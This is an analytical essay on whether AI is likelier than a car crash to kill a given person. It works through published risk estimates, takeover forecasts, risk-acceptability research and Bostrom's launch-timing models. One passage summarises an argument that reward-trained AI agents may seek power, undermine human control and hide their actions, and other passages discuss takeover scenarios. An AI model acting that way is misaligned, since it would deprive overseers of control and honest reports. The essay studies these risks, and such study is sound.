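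The 1 in 6 figure appears to come from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), where it is the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Ord means an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which could be extinction but could also be a permanent tyranny with billions of survivors. His figure was a considered estimate, unlike Stern's, a modelling assumption that newspapers mistook for an estimate in 2016. But the blurb misreported Ord's figure as a person's lifetime risk of death.

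The blurb's ratio also includes catastrophes not caused by AI. Ord put the risk from AI alone at 1 in 10 over the century, or about 8 percent over 79 years if the risk is spread evenly. On that estimate, AI is still more likely than a car crash to kill a given person, as long as an AI catastrophe has at least a 1 in 8 chance of killing them.

A more optimistic blogger puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 1 or 2 percent, but still tells readers that their odds of dying from AI are "a lot higher" than their odds of dying in a car accident.

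The software company AE Studio goes further in *AGI Is Probably What Will Kill You*, which ranks AI above cancer, car accidents and nuclear war as a risk of "death or loss of autonomy". The ranking counts people who survive under the control of AI along with those it kills, but counts only deaths for the other causes.

Paul Christiano's 2026 claim about his Toronto audience is also of the bolder kind, because it ranks AI against every other cause of death. He had used similar words earlier, when Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that "the most likely way we die" involves people having deployed AI everywhere, instead of AI coming out of the blue. That remark was about how AI might kill people and did not estimate how likely that was.

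### A calculation from 2022

The clearest attempt to work out the bolder claim is a 2022 forum post by a pseudonymous 23-year-old man in Britain. He was tired of hearing that AI safety matters only to people who care about distant generations, and wanted to show that AI threatened him personally. He chose a 30-year period and used three inputs.

The first two came from researchers at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Ajeya Cotra had estimated the chance, for each future year, that people would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can. Joseph Carlsmith's report implied a 7.9 percent chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived. For other causes of death, the writer used British actuarial tables, which gave a man of his age a 5.3 percent chance of dying within 30 years.

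His result for AI was 3.7 percent. Dividing that by 7.9 percent shows that he was assuming about a 47 percent chance of AGI by 2052:

0.47 × 0.079 = 0.037

AI's share of his total risk of dying young was then

3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3) = 41 percent

The 41 percent figure is the chance that AI would be the cause if he died within 30 years. His chance of dying from AI in that time was 3.7 percent, and on these numbers he had a 91 percent chance of being alive at 53.

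The writer estimated that no other cause accounted for more than a quarter of the 5.3 percent, so AI would be the most likely single cause if its risk was above about 1.3 percent, even if that was less than half the total. The risk from road crashes is much lower. They kill about 1,700 of Britain's 67 million people a year, which comes to roughly 0.1 percent over 30 years for a man.

The estimate for AI could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the next table shows how an error that large would affect each claim.

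| Estimate for AI | Chance that AI kills him within 30 years | AI's share of his risk of dying | Likeliest single cause? | Likelier than a road death? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower | 0.37% | 6.5% | No | Yes |
| As published | 3.7% | 41% | Yes | Yes |
| Ten times higher | 37% | 87% | Yes | Yes |

The comparison with road deaths still holds if the estimate is ten times too high or too low, but the claim about the most likely cause of death is wrong if the estimate is about three times too high.

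It also fails if some other catastrophe is more dangerous. One reader added nuclear war to the spreadsheet, with a 0.39 percent chance each year of an exchange between the United States and Russia and a 50 percent chance that it would kill a given person in Britain. The risk comes to 5.7 percent over 30 years, more than AI and slightly more than all the ordinary causes together. The writer admitted he was surprised and added a caveat. He was used to hearing people compare AI with other dangers as causes of extinction, and nuclear war looks small on that measure because it would probably leave survivors, even though it adds a great deal to one person's risk of dying.

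### Whether advanced AI arrives and causes a catastrophe

Every version of the claim multiplies the same three chances:

personal risk = chance that advanced AI arrives × chance that it then causes a catastrophe × chance that the catastrophe kills you

All three have to refer to the same period, and the person has to be alive when the catastrophe happens.

Forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than the 2022 calculation assumed, which put the chance of AGI by 2052 below 50 percent. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion introduced by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gives a more than 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His fellow researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20 percent, but still gives 2040 as his median date for full automation.

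But an earlier arrival of AGI can change his answer only by a limited amount. If AGI were certain to arrive within the 30 years and nothing else changed, the risk from AI would rise from 3.7 to 7.9 percent, and its share from 41 to 60 percent. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives.

Carlsmith's 7.9 percent is also out of date, because he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. The writer himself thought the published figures were too low. He would have guessed a 25 percent chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived and a 50 percent chance that it would arrive by 2040, which gives a 12.5 percent chance of catastrophe from AGI arriving by then. He also warned that nearly everyone who had analysed the question seriously was already inclined to worry about it.

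Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gives two reasons for expecting things to go wrong. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which may teach them to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. And once AI can do all the work of AI research, it could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than people have made in nearly a decade, leaving little time to fix the training. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano sees about a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence, AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if developers do not slow down. Christiano also puts the risk of takeover in that year nearer 10 percent than 1 percent. If a takeover requires superintelligence, those figures imply a chance of very roughly 30 percent that superintelligence leads to one, which would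 put the conditional risk far above 7.9 percent.

This reasoning could fail in several ways. Progress could stall, governments could stop it, developers could learn to control what they build, or the systems could turn out to treat people well without much control. Patel describes the last possibility as an important point of dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo, who disagree about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. Axios also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgment that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, which is reassuring about those systems but doesn't settle whether later ones could.

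One reader of the optimistic blogger's post thought even 1 percent was far too high, and guessed that the risk of human extinction from all causes over the next ten years is about 1 in 10 million. That is less than the risk of dying on a single car trip. The reader started from the lifespan of a typical mammal species, about a million years, which suggests a risk of 1 in 100,000 per decade. He then divided that by 100 because humans live all over the globe and are unlikely to be wiped out by competition from another species or by a change in climate.

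Like the long survival of the genus *Homo*, this is evidence only about natural dangers, because no mammal in the record built something more capable than itself. The reader said he would change his mind if an AI catastrophe killed a million people in a year, or if a quantitative model based on data gave a high estimate of the risk. Asking for a model is reasonable, but waiting for a million deaths assumes that a smaller disaster would come before the largest one, which may not happen.

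### A takeover is not the same as a death

Carlsmith was mainly estimating the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity, but the 2022 calculation counted every such case as a death, as a reader pointed out at the time. The size of the correction depends on how many people a takeover would kill, and hardly anyone who estimates the chance of a takeover also estimates the number of deaths.

Christiano's definition of an AI takeover does not require anyone to die. In the lecture, as Wells quotes it, the AI systems "call the shots" as humans do today, and a person trying to stop them would have as much success as someone trying to stop the US military. He thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the change, or soon afterwards if they could not keep the environment habitable. Even if people survived, he would still count the takeover as the end of human self-determination.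 In the September statement, he wrote that after a permanent loss of control "most people could die".

Neither phrase is precise enough to put into a formula, but an example shows how much depends on them. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a takeover kills many people, and that "many" means half of humanity. A given person's chance of dying in a takeover is then 30 percent, so a 10 percent chance of takeover means a 3 percent chance of death, well above a newborn's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash. If "many" means one person in twenty, the chance of death is 0.3 percent, well below the car crash risk.

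An estimate that covers only extinction or disempowerment also needs an upward correction, because it leaves out deaths AI could cause without a takeover. For example, AI could help someone release a disease or start a war that kills a tenth of the world's population.

### Matching the years

The 2022 post said that its numbers looked large partly because they covered only dying young. Over a long enough period, the chance of dying from other causes goes to 100 percent, while the writer's chance of dying from AI could never exceed 7.9 percent. On his own inputs, AI was his most likely cause of death before 53, but heart disease and cancer were each more likely to kill him eventually, so a headline that left out the word "young" would have been wrong.

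The opposite mismatch is to compare a warning about AI that covers three years with the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash, which are 1 in 101. For the average American, this understates the risk from AI relative to car crashes by a factor of about 26.

A person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe depends on their age, because they have to live long enough to experience it. Of Americans who reach 70, 56 percent reach 85. If a catastrophe came 15 years from now, a 70-year-old would be little more than half as likely as a 20-year-old to be alive when it happened. If it came within three years, nearly everyone in both age groups would still be alive.

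### How large the risk from AI would have to be

The next table shows how high the chance of dying from AI would have to be for each claim to be true, for Americans at three ages. It is based on the 2024 US life table and federal counts of crash deaths and deaths by cause. The crash figures are accurate to within a few percent, and the others are rougher.

| Age now | To beat a car crash over 10 years | To beat every other cause over 10 years | To beat a car crash over the rest of life | To beat every other cause over the rest of life |
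|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16% | about 0.4% (accidents) | 0.8% | about 19% (heart disease) |
| 45 | 0.13% | about 0.8% (cancer) | 0.5% | about 19% (heart disease) |
| 70 | 0.11% | about 6% (cancer or heart disease) | 0.2% | about 19% (heart disease) |

The 19 percent is lower than the lifetime risk of heart disease because anyone whom AI kills soon cannot die of heart disease later. Suppose AI kills a person within the next few years with probability p, and otherwise never does. A 20-year-old who escapes has the usual 23 percent chance of dying of heart disease, so AI is the likeliest cause if

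p > 0.23 × (1 − p)

which is true when p is above 18.7 percent. The figure barely changes with age, because the remaining lifetime risk of heart disease barely does. If the danger from AI were spread over many decades, the calculation would have to follow both risks year by year.

Over ten years, the risk from AI needed to make it the most likely cause of death is far lower for young people, because they are less likely to die of other causes. At 30 it is about 0.6 percent, which is again the risk of dying in an accident. Someone who thinks AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade should therefore consider it the most likely cause of death in that decade for most people under 45, but not for a 70-year-old. They should still expect almost everyone to eventually die of something else.

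The optimistic blogger put the risk from AI at 1 or 2 percent without giving a time period. That is equal to or double an American newborn's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, which is hardly "a lot higher", and two to four times the remaining crash risk at age 45. If the whole AI risk falls within the next ten years, it is 6 to 15 times the crash risk of a 20-year-old or a 45-year-old over the same period, and "a lot higher" is correct. British roads kill about a fifth as many people per head as American ones, so in Britain the same 1 or 2 percent is roughly five to ten times the lifetime crash risk.

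The comparison also depends on how causes of death are grouped. A reader of the 2022 post split up the accidents and found that the two most likely causes of death for Americans of college age were suicide and vehicle accidents, each at about 1 in 6,000 a year. The reader then argued that AI probably belonged near the top of that list already. A 50 percent chance of AGI over the next 20 years or so, with a 10 percent chance of dying if it arrives, averages out to a risk of 1 in 400 a year. If the first year carried only a tenth of that risk, it would be 1 in 4,000, still higher than 1 in 6,000. I expect many people to reject the 10 percent, but a pessimist needs to assume little for AI to rank near the top when the comparison is with one year of a student's life.

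### What Christiano said

Christiano gave the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto on November 9, 2026, according to the schedule on the AI Safety Foundation's *AI alignment* (2026). He had published his own figures two months earlier, and gave more in Patel's interview a week later. The figures differ in the outcome and period they cover and the condition they assume.

| Date in 2026 | Outcome | Period | Condition | Chance |
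|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 9 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year | None | 4% |
| September 9 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 3 years | None | 15% |
| November 9 | AI takeover | 3 years | Developers build as fast as they can | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November 16 | AI takeover | 1 year | None | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November 16 | AI takeover | 1 year | Full speed, without precautions that slow it much | "Significantly more than" 10% |
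| November 16 | Superintelligence | 1 year | Developers do not slow down | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" |

None of these figures is a person's chance of dying. Christiano said the September figures express his subjective beliefs and show roughly how big he thinks the problem is. He did not claim to have a model behind them.

It is unclear how much his estimate rose between September and November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reads the phrase "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" as an estimate of about 10 percent. But measured by ratio, anything above about 3 percent is closer to 10 than to 1, so the phrase is compatible with September's 4 percent. Even so, he had probably become more worried. Constantin reports that he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results AI systems had produced in about a month, and in the lecture he called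 the field's trajectory over the previous three to six months "extremely alarming".

Some of the coverage changed what he said. Wilkins attributes to him a 20 percent chance that within a year people will be unable to live normally because they are "dead or enslaved". Those words are from Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, attributes them to Shlegeris. Wilkins also changed the timeframe for the coin flip from three years to "the next year or so". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is sympathetic and keeps the condition about going as fast as possible, but gives the 50 percent as the chance that "things end disastrously" and omits the three-year timeframe.

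### The critics

Dellinger points out that some researchers raising the alarm work for nonprofits that need donations, and that urgency helps fundraising. That is a reason to check their arguments, though it doesn't explain Christiano's views very well. Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is close to the one he might have described in 2016.

Wilkins objects that Christiano's seat on the OpenAI board undermines his position, and asks why someone with these beliefs isn't ripping wires out of the walls. Christiano says he joined because OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it rose to the occasion. He has also said that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, a view he admits few people share. He may have chosen the wrong way to act on his beliefs, but he could still be right about the risk,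 and the objection gives no reason to revise the probability.

Dellinger also wonders whether the remark applied mainly to people who work in AI, since more exposure might mean more risk. That would make sense for cars, where someone who drives twice as far runs about twice the risk. But an AI takeover would expose everyone alive at the time, including people who had never used a chatbot.

The more serious criticism is that Christiano's published figures do not establish his claim about the audience. Cancer is the leading cause of death in Canada and accounts for about a quarter of deaths. By the same calculation as before, AI would need about a 20 percent chance of killing a Canadian in the next few years to be the most likely cause of their death. The September estimate of 15 percent over three years is too low even if a takeover killed everybody.

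The 50 percent chance of takeover would be enough to support Christiano's remark if a takeover killed at least 40 percent of people. But that estimate applies only if developers go as fast as they can, which Christiano hopes governments will prevent. If the overall chance of takeover were 30 percent, a takeover would have to kill two thirds of people. He may believe something like that, or that considerable danger remains after the three years. Either would make his remark consistent, but he would have to say how likely a takeover is to kill the people in the room, and the statements quoted here don't include that estimate.

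The claim would be much easier to defend if he had limited it to deaths in the next three years. For a 45-year-old American, the most likely other cause of death in that period carries a risk of about 0.2 percent. If the chance of an AI takeover is 15 percent, the risk of being killed by AI would exceed that if a takeover killed more than 1 person in 75. To exceed the risk of dying in a car crash over the same period, a takeover would have to kill only about 1 in 370.

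## Whether a risk smaller than driving is therefore acceptable

People who show that a new technology is less deadly than driving usually want their audience to draw a further conclusion. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. People accept the risk of driving.
2. The new risk is smaller.
3. So people should accept the new risk.

The conclusion also depends on a premise that speakers rarely state, which is that anyone who accepts one risk should accept every smaller one. Taken literally, that premise sets no limit on total risk. A hundred new hazards, each a tenth as deadly as driving, would each be acceptable on its own. Together they would give a person about a 9 percent lifetime chance of being killed, compared with 1 percent for driving.

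### The case for the argument

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (*Science*, 1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr made the classic case for learning from the risks people already run. He assumed that societies adjust to an established technology by trial and error until most people find its balance of risks and benefits acceptable. If so, accident statistics show how much risk people accept for a given benefit. Starr counted about four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts, and used that number as a standard for nuclear power.

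This method has an advantage over asking people because it relies on what they do. In the seat-belt studies of the early 1980s, questionnaires led to quite different conclusions from a parking attendant's notes.

Starr's results don't support the argument that any risk smaller than driving is acceptable, though. He concluded that people tolerate voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. If driving is voluntary, an involuntary hazard with the same benefit could carry at most about a thousandth of its risk to be tolerated. An American's yearly risk of dying in a crash is 126 in a million, or 126 micromorts, so the limit would be about 0.13 micromorts a year, which is the risk of a single car trip.

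*Catalog of risks* (Cohen and Lee, 1979) puts many hazards on one scale by converting them into lost life expectancy. Its list includes radiation, accidents, diseases, overweight, tobacco, coffee and saccharin, and it compares the nuclear industry's radiation with the risks of competing activities. The conversion multiplies the chance of dying from a hazard by the years of life its victims lose. At 2024 rates, an American newborn has a 0.9 percent chance of dying in a crash, and crash victims lose about 35 years on average, so crashes reduce a newborn's life expectancy by nearly four months. This measure gives more weight to a death at 20 than to one at 90, unlike a count of micromorts.

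A list like this can show people that they are worrying about a hazard that shortens their lives by minutes while ignoring one that shortens them by months. Governments can make the same mistake in their spending. In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that moving American spending from expensive safety measures to cheaper ones could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year at no extra cost. Anyone who rejects all comparisons between unlike risks has to justify allowing those deaths.

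But this kind of consistency depends on the cost of preventing a death, which can't be worked out from the size of the risk alone. A government should remove a tiny risk if doing so is nearly free, and may reasonably leave a larger one alone if every remedy is ruinously expensive. The case for consistent spending is strong, but it doesn't establish that people should accept any risk smaller than that of driving.

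### Calabresi's gift

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to test the first premise, that people accept driving, on his students. Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) reprints the thought experiment from his 1985 book *Ideals, Beliefs, Attitudes, and the Law*. An evil deity offers to give society anything people want, whether their wish is noble, indecent or selfish. The one exception is that the gift can't save lives, a restriction Calabresi later drops. In return, the deity will choose a thousand young men and women at random each year to die horribly.

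Nearly all the students refused, and were shocked that anyone could ask. Calabresi then asked how the gift differs from the automobile, which he said took some 55,000 lives a year. (That is closer to the American toll of the early 1970s. By the mid-1980s it was about 45,000.)

The deity's offer carried a risk of about 4 micromorts a year for each American at the time, roughly one forty-fifth of the risk from crashes. So the students refused a risk much smaller than one they ran every day, even though they could name any benefit in return.

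A defender of the argument would say that the students were inconsistent and should have taken the gift. However, some differences between the gift and the car could justify refusing it. The deity kills on purpose, while road deaths are a side effect. Drivers can reduce their danger by being careful, but nobody can avoid a random draw. The deity's toll is also fixed at a thousand lives, whereas people have spent decades reducing road deaths through seat-belt laws, airbags and drunk-driving patrols. A society that had simply accepted the risk would not have taken these measures.

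The students may also have rejected the gift because someone asked them. No one ever held a vote on whether the car's benefits were worth its deaths. Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, retells Calabresi's story and notes that the first American car advertisement, in 1898, promised buyers that they could "Dispense With a Horse." Evans (2008), in *Death in Traffic*, observes that the harm results from many decisions at many levels, from individual road users to the heads of governments and companies. No one making those decisions agrees to 39,254 deaths a year, the federal count for 2024, which included 7,080 pedestrians.

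Many drivers also have no practical way to get to work without a car. Their driving shows that they prefer the risk to losing their job, but it doesn't show that they find the risk acceptable.

### Everyday risk in official rules

In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, the US Supreme Court's lead opinion held that "safe" does not mean risk-free, and gave driving a car as an example of a risky activity that few people would call unsafe.

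Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face from other causes. This goal covers deaths soon after an accident and applies to the average person within about a mile of the plant. A second goal sets the same percentage for cancer deaths.

The National Safety Council counted about 196,000 preventable deaths in 2024, which puts the average American's risk of accidental death at about 576 micromorts a year. A thousandth of that is 0.58 micromorts a year, about the risk of four or five car trips. Over a lifetime, that is a risk of roughly 1 in 22,000.

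The commission's rule is much better than "smaller than driving" because it requires a wide margin, so several such hazards together would still add little to a person's risk. The commission also compared nuclear power with its real alternatives, wanting it to be about as safe as other practical ways of generating electricity, or safer.

The rule still has some of the weaknesses of the argument behind it. Accidental deaths per person have risen since 1986, largely because of overdoses and falls, so a thousandth of the total is now a larger risk. But a rise in overdoses doesn't make it more reasonable to expose a plant's neighbours to radiation. A limit on deaths also misses other losses. Radiation from the Fukushima accident in 2011 killed nobody in the first weeks, so a measure of prompt deaths would leave out the harm to the more than 100,000 people who had to leave their homes.

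### What size leaves out

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave the standard reply to Starr. They objected that past behavior is a poor guide to what people want now, and that choices reveal preferences only if people know the risks and have decent options. The risk of a cancer that takes 30 years to develop hardly affects what people buy today. Starr's method also assumes that existing arrangements are the right ones, and takes little account of who bears the risk and who gets the benefit.

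They then asked people directly, which Starr had avoided. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and said how much risk would be acceptable for each. The members generally thought current risks were too high. Their ratings of existing risk were only weakly related to their ratings of benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society has already balanced risk against benefit. But they called higher levels of risk acceptable for activities and technologies they rated as more beneficial.

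The sample was small and unusual, and people can tell a researcher that the world should be safer without giving anything up. Still, the study is direct evidence against the premise that people accept the risks they live with. When other researchers repeated it almost 40 years later with a more diverse group of Americans, they found nearly the same ranking of risks, with dread playing a larger part than before.

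The simplest reason a smaller risk can be less acceptable than a larger one is that it may bring less benefit. A year of road travel carries a risk of about 100 micromorts, but it gets a person to work, to hospital and to see friends. A factory leak that added 1 micromort and benefited nobody would be less acceptable, even though its risk is a hundred times smaller.

Whether people choose a risk matters partly because their choice is evidence that they benefit from taking it. Someone who goes skiing presumably thinks the day is worth the danger, and is usually a better judge of that than an official. An imposed risk comes with no such evidence, so whoever imposes it has to show that the people exposed gain enough to justify it. Control is a weaker reason for treating risks differently, because drivers tend to overrate their own skill, and pedestrians and bus passengers have little control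 over whether they die in a crash.

A small risk can still be unfair. A driver gets most of the benefit of a trip and takes much of the risk, whereas a plant's owners may profit from it while living far from its pollution. The size of the individual risk is an even less adequate guide to whether a hazard is acceptable if the hazard could kill a whole community at once.

Fischhoff's most useful later point is that, strictly speaking, people accept options, not risks. Suppose a new heater carries half the annual risk of driving, and another with the same price and performance carries a hundredth. Nobody should buy the first one, even though it is safer than driving. Driving is a good benchmark for a driverless taxi because the taxi would replace it, but a heater, a pesticide or an AI system that designs drugs would not.

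### How audiences respond

In their 1988 manual for chemical plant managers, Covello, Sandman and Slovic sorted risk comparisons into five ranks by how acceptable the public would find them. The top rank consisted of comparisons of the same risk at two dates, comparisons with an official standard, and comparisons of different estimates of one risk. Comparisons of the options for solving a problem were in the second rank. Comparisons of unrelated risks came last, and the worst kind compared an imposed, unfamiliar hazard with driving or smoking. They advised managers to use these only with extreme caution.

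The ranking came from experience rather than experiments. When Roth and colleagues asked four diverse groups of people to judge 14 of the manual's example statements, they found no correlation between the judgments and the predicted order. With only 14 statements, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. But a manager following the manual would have expected a strong one.

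Slovic and Covello, who had co-written the manual, replied with Nancy Kraus that the surprisingly good ratings for unrelated comparisons suggested that earlier criticism "may have been misplaced". When Lord Rothschild recommended such comparisons in a BBC lecture in 1978, for example, *Nature* called them "the kindergarten of risk".

Slovic and colleagues also gave reasons for caution. Roth and colleagues had used a single scenario, in which a manager prepares to speak to a concerned but calm community. Slovic and colleagues expected comparisons between unrelated risks to do worse with an angry or distrustful audience. The statement that did well had also offered the comparison only as a way to understand the size of the risk, without claiming that people should therefore accept the risk.

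Their mock trial over asbestos in a school tested the stronger claim. Of the jurors who saw the table of everyday risks before deciding, 30 percent convicted the supplier, compared with 54 percent of those who voted without seeing it. In the table, the lifetime risk was 11 per million from eating peanut butter every day and 170 per million from a daily diet drink, compared with 0.23 per million from asbestos for the school's pupils.

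A third group of 60 jurors saw the same table and then read a critique by an expert witness for the school. The witness said that accepting one risk does not commit anyone to accepting a smaller one, that asbestos gave the pupils no benefit to offset its risk, and that most of the risks in the table were voluntary. In this group 52 percent voted to convict, and the average risk rating was 3.53 out of 7, the same as among jurors who had never seen the table.

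So a short rebuttal was enough to cancel the effect of the comparison completely. It is less clear which part did it, because the witness also argued that the asbestos figure might be inaccurate, since fibre levels rise during repairs. Some jurors may have doubted the number and not the logic. Jurors who saw the table without the critique rated the risk 2.48 on average, while those who read both rated it 3.53. The points about benefit and choice give no reason to think the risk is larger, so the higher rating suggests that some jurors did doubt the number.

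Sandman, the manual's remaining author, kept its main warning in *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?* (1993). He tells speakers to ask whether they are trying to decide in advance what the audience should accept. He also suggests they imagine hearing the comparison about a risk that worries them, and ask whether they would find it useful or irritating. The experiments support the warning about acceptability better than they support the five-rank list.

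### A plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing

People who worry about AI make the reverse argument, choosing a benchmark that makes the risk look intolerable. In a *New York Times* essay in March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say it has a 10 percent chance of a fatal crash. They took the 10 percent figure from the 2022 survey of AI researchers.

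That survey is weak support for the passenger analogy. A different wording halved the median answer, and the outcome included permanent disempowerment, which some or all of the "passengers" might survive. The respondents were researchers from across the field, few of whom were building the most advanced systems.

Even if the 10 percent figure is right, comparing it to a plane flight makes it look much larger. It is about 12 million times the risk of dying on one American airline flight, but only about ten times an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash. The lifetime risk is the fairer comparison for a transition that happens once, because the per-flight risk covers only one of the many flights a person takes.

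Noetel (2026) uses aviation in a similar way in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, comparing the risk that expert forecasters see in AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day and saying that nobody would fly under those conditions. Five full Dreamliners carry about 1,500 people. That is less than half the number killed in road crashes worldwide each day, which is more than 3,200 by Wittasek's figures, yet people continue to drive.

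Noetel prefers the aviation benchmark because 94 percent of Australians surveyed expected AI to meet aviation safety standards. This gives the benchmark some support, since people are entitled to ask for more safety than they get from cars. The support would be stronger if respondents had also said what they would give up for that extra safety.

Comparing advanced AI to a plane that might crash understates the downside of refusing. Someone who declines to board misses a trip, but stays safe in the terminal and can take a later flight. People who go without advanced AI give up potential benefits much larger than a trip, and they still face disease, old age and war. A passenger might sensibly accept a 10 percent risk of crashing if the plane were the last one out of a besieged city.

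The analogy is too favourable to AI developers on consent, though. A traveller can refuse to board, but a person who wants nothing to do with AI would still be exposed to its risks, and so would their children.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have risky surgery, rather than to someone boarding a plane. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing. On this view, the risk from AI should be compared with the certainty of dying without it.

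Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

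(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 percent.

That result depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400 years. If a successful launch adds only 20 years, Bostrom calculates that the highest tolerable risk is 33 percent. Success might also leave ageing as it is. The table shows how the limit changes with the chance that a successful launch delivers the long lives, if people otherwise live their usual 40 more years.

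| Chance that success brings 1,400-year lives | Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest risk that still raises life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 years | 97% |
| 10% | 176 years | 77% |
| 1% | 54 years | 25% |
| 0% | 40 years | 0% |

Even at 1 percent, the limit is far above the 10 percent risk that seemed absurd on a plane. The limit is so high because the model measures outcomes in average years of life, which lets a small chance of an enormous gain outweigh almost anything. By the same calculation, a launch certain to kill 96 percent of people would be worthwhile if the other 4 percent lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom has said that the model is meant to show only when launching raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He also notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. His later models give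 less weight to each extra year.

Bostrom recognises that the choice between now and never is also unrealistic, because people could launch later, after more work on safety. His example of a patient with only months to live makes waiting look more dangerous than it is for most people, since the average person has 40 years left.

His second model allows for delay. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people die before the launch. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk, then the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

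(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40 and m₁ at 1 in 1,400. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and the launch point is about 19 percent. People should then wait nine years if the risk starts at 50 percent, but launch immediately if it starts at 10 percent, as in the plane analogy. At 10 percent, a year's delay would cut the risk by only 1 percentage point, while 2.5 percent of people would die during that year.

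The model's death rate of 2.5 percent a year is too high for a short delay. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, a third of the model's rate. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today will die decades from now. With the actual rate, the launch point falls to about 6 percent, and the best response to a 10 percent risk is to wait roughly four years. The difference matters less for delays of several decades, because today's population would be much older by then.

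The best delay also depends on a person's age. An American aged 20 has a 0.9 percent chance of dying before 30, so waiting ten years would be well worth it if it halved a 10 percent risk. A 70-year-old has a 44 percent chance of dying before 85 and might well prefer a shorter delay. Bostrom agrees that people's interests conflict, and argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose.

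Critics' strongest objection to the analogy is about consent. A surgeon can't operate on a whole ward without consent just because the patients would live longer on average. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. That is a guess, but a survey could test it.

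Commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation leaves out much of what patients care about, such as their children's happiness or the survival of the world. Bostrom replied that his paper deliberately considers only the interests of people alive today. He would not endorse that standpoint as the whole truth, but he argued that it may be part of a sound view and so is worth working out. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it means the analogy with surgery can't settle what anyone should do, because a heart patient who dies in surgery leaves other people behind, while human extinction would kill everyone and prevent every future life.

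Other commenters pointed out that the analogy omits the possibility that AI might leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude, which could be worse than killing them. It also omits the possibility, they said, that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepted that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that it has been slow so far.

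He also doubts that a pause would go as planned. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or into secret programmes, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He tentatively advises moving quickly until developers can build superintelligence, then pausing briefly to test the actual system before deploying it. This advice would be easier to accept if developers could be relied on to stop when the test results were bad.
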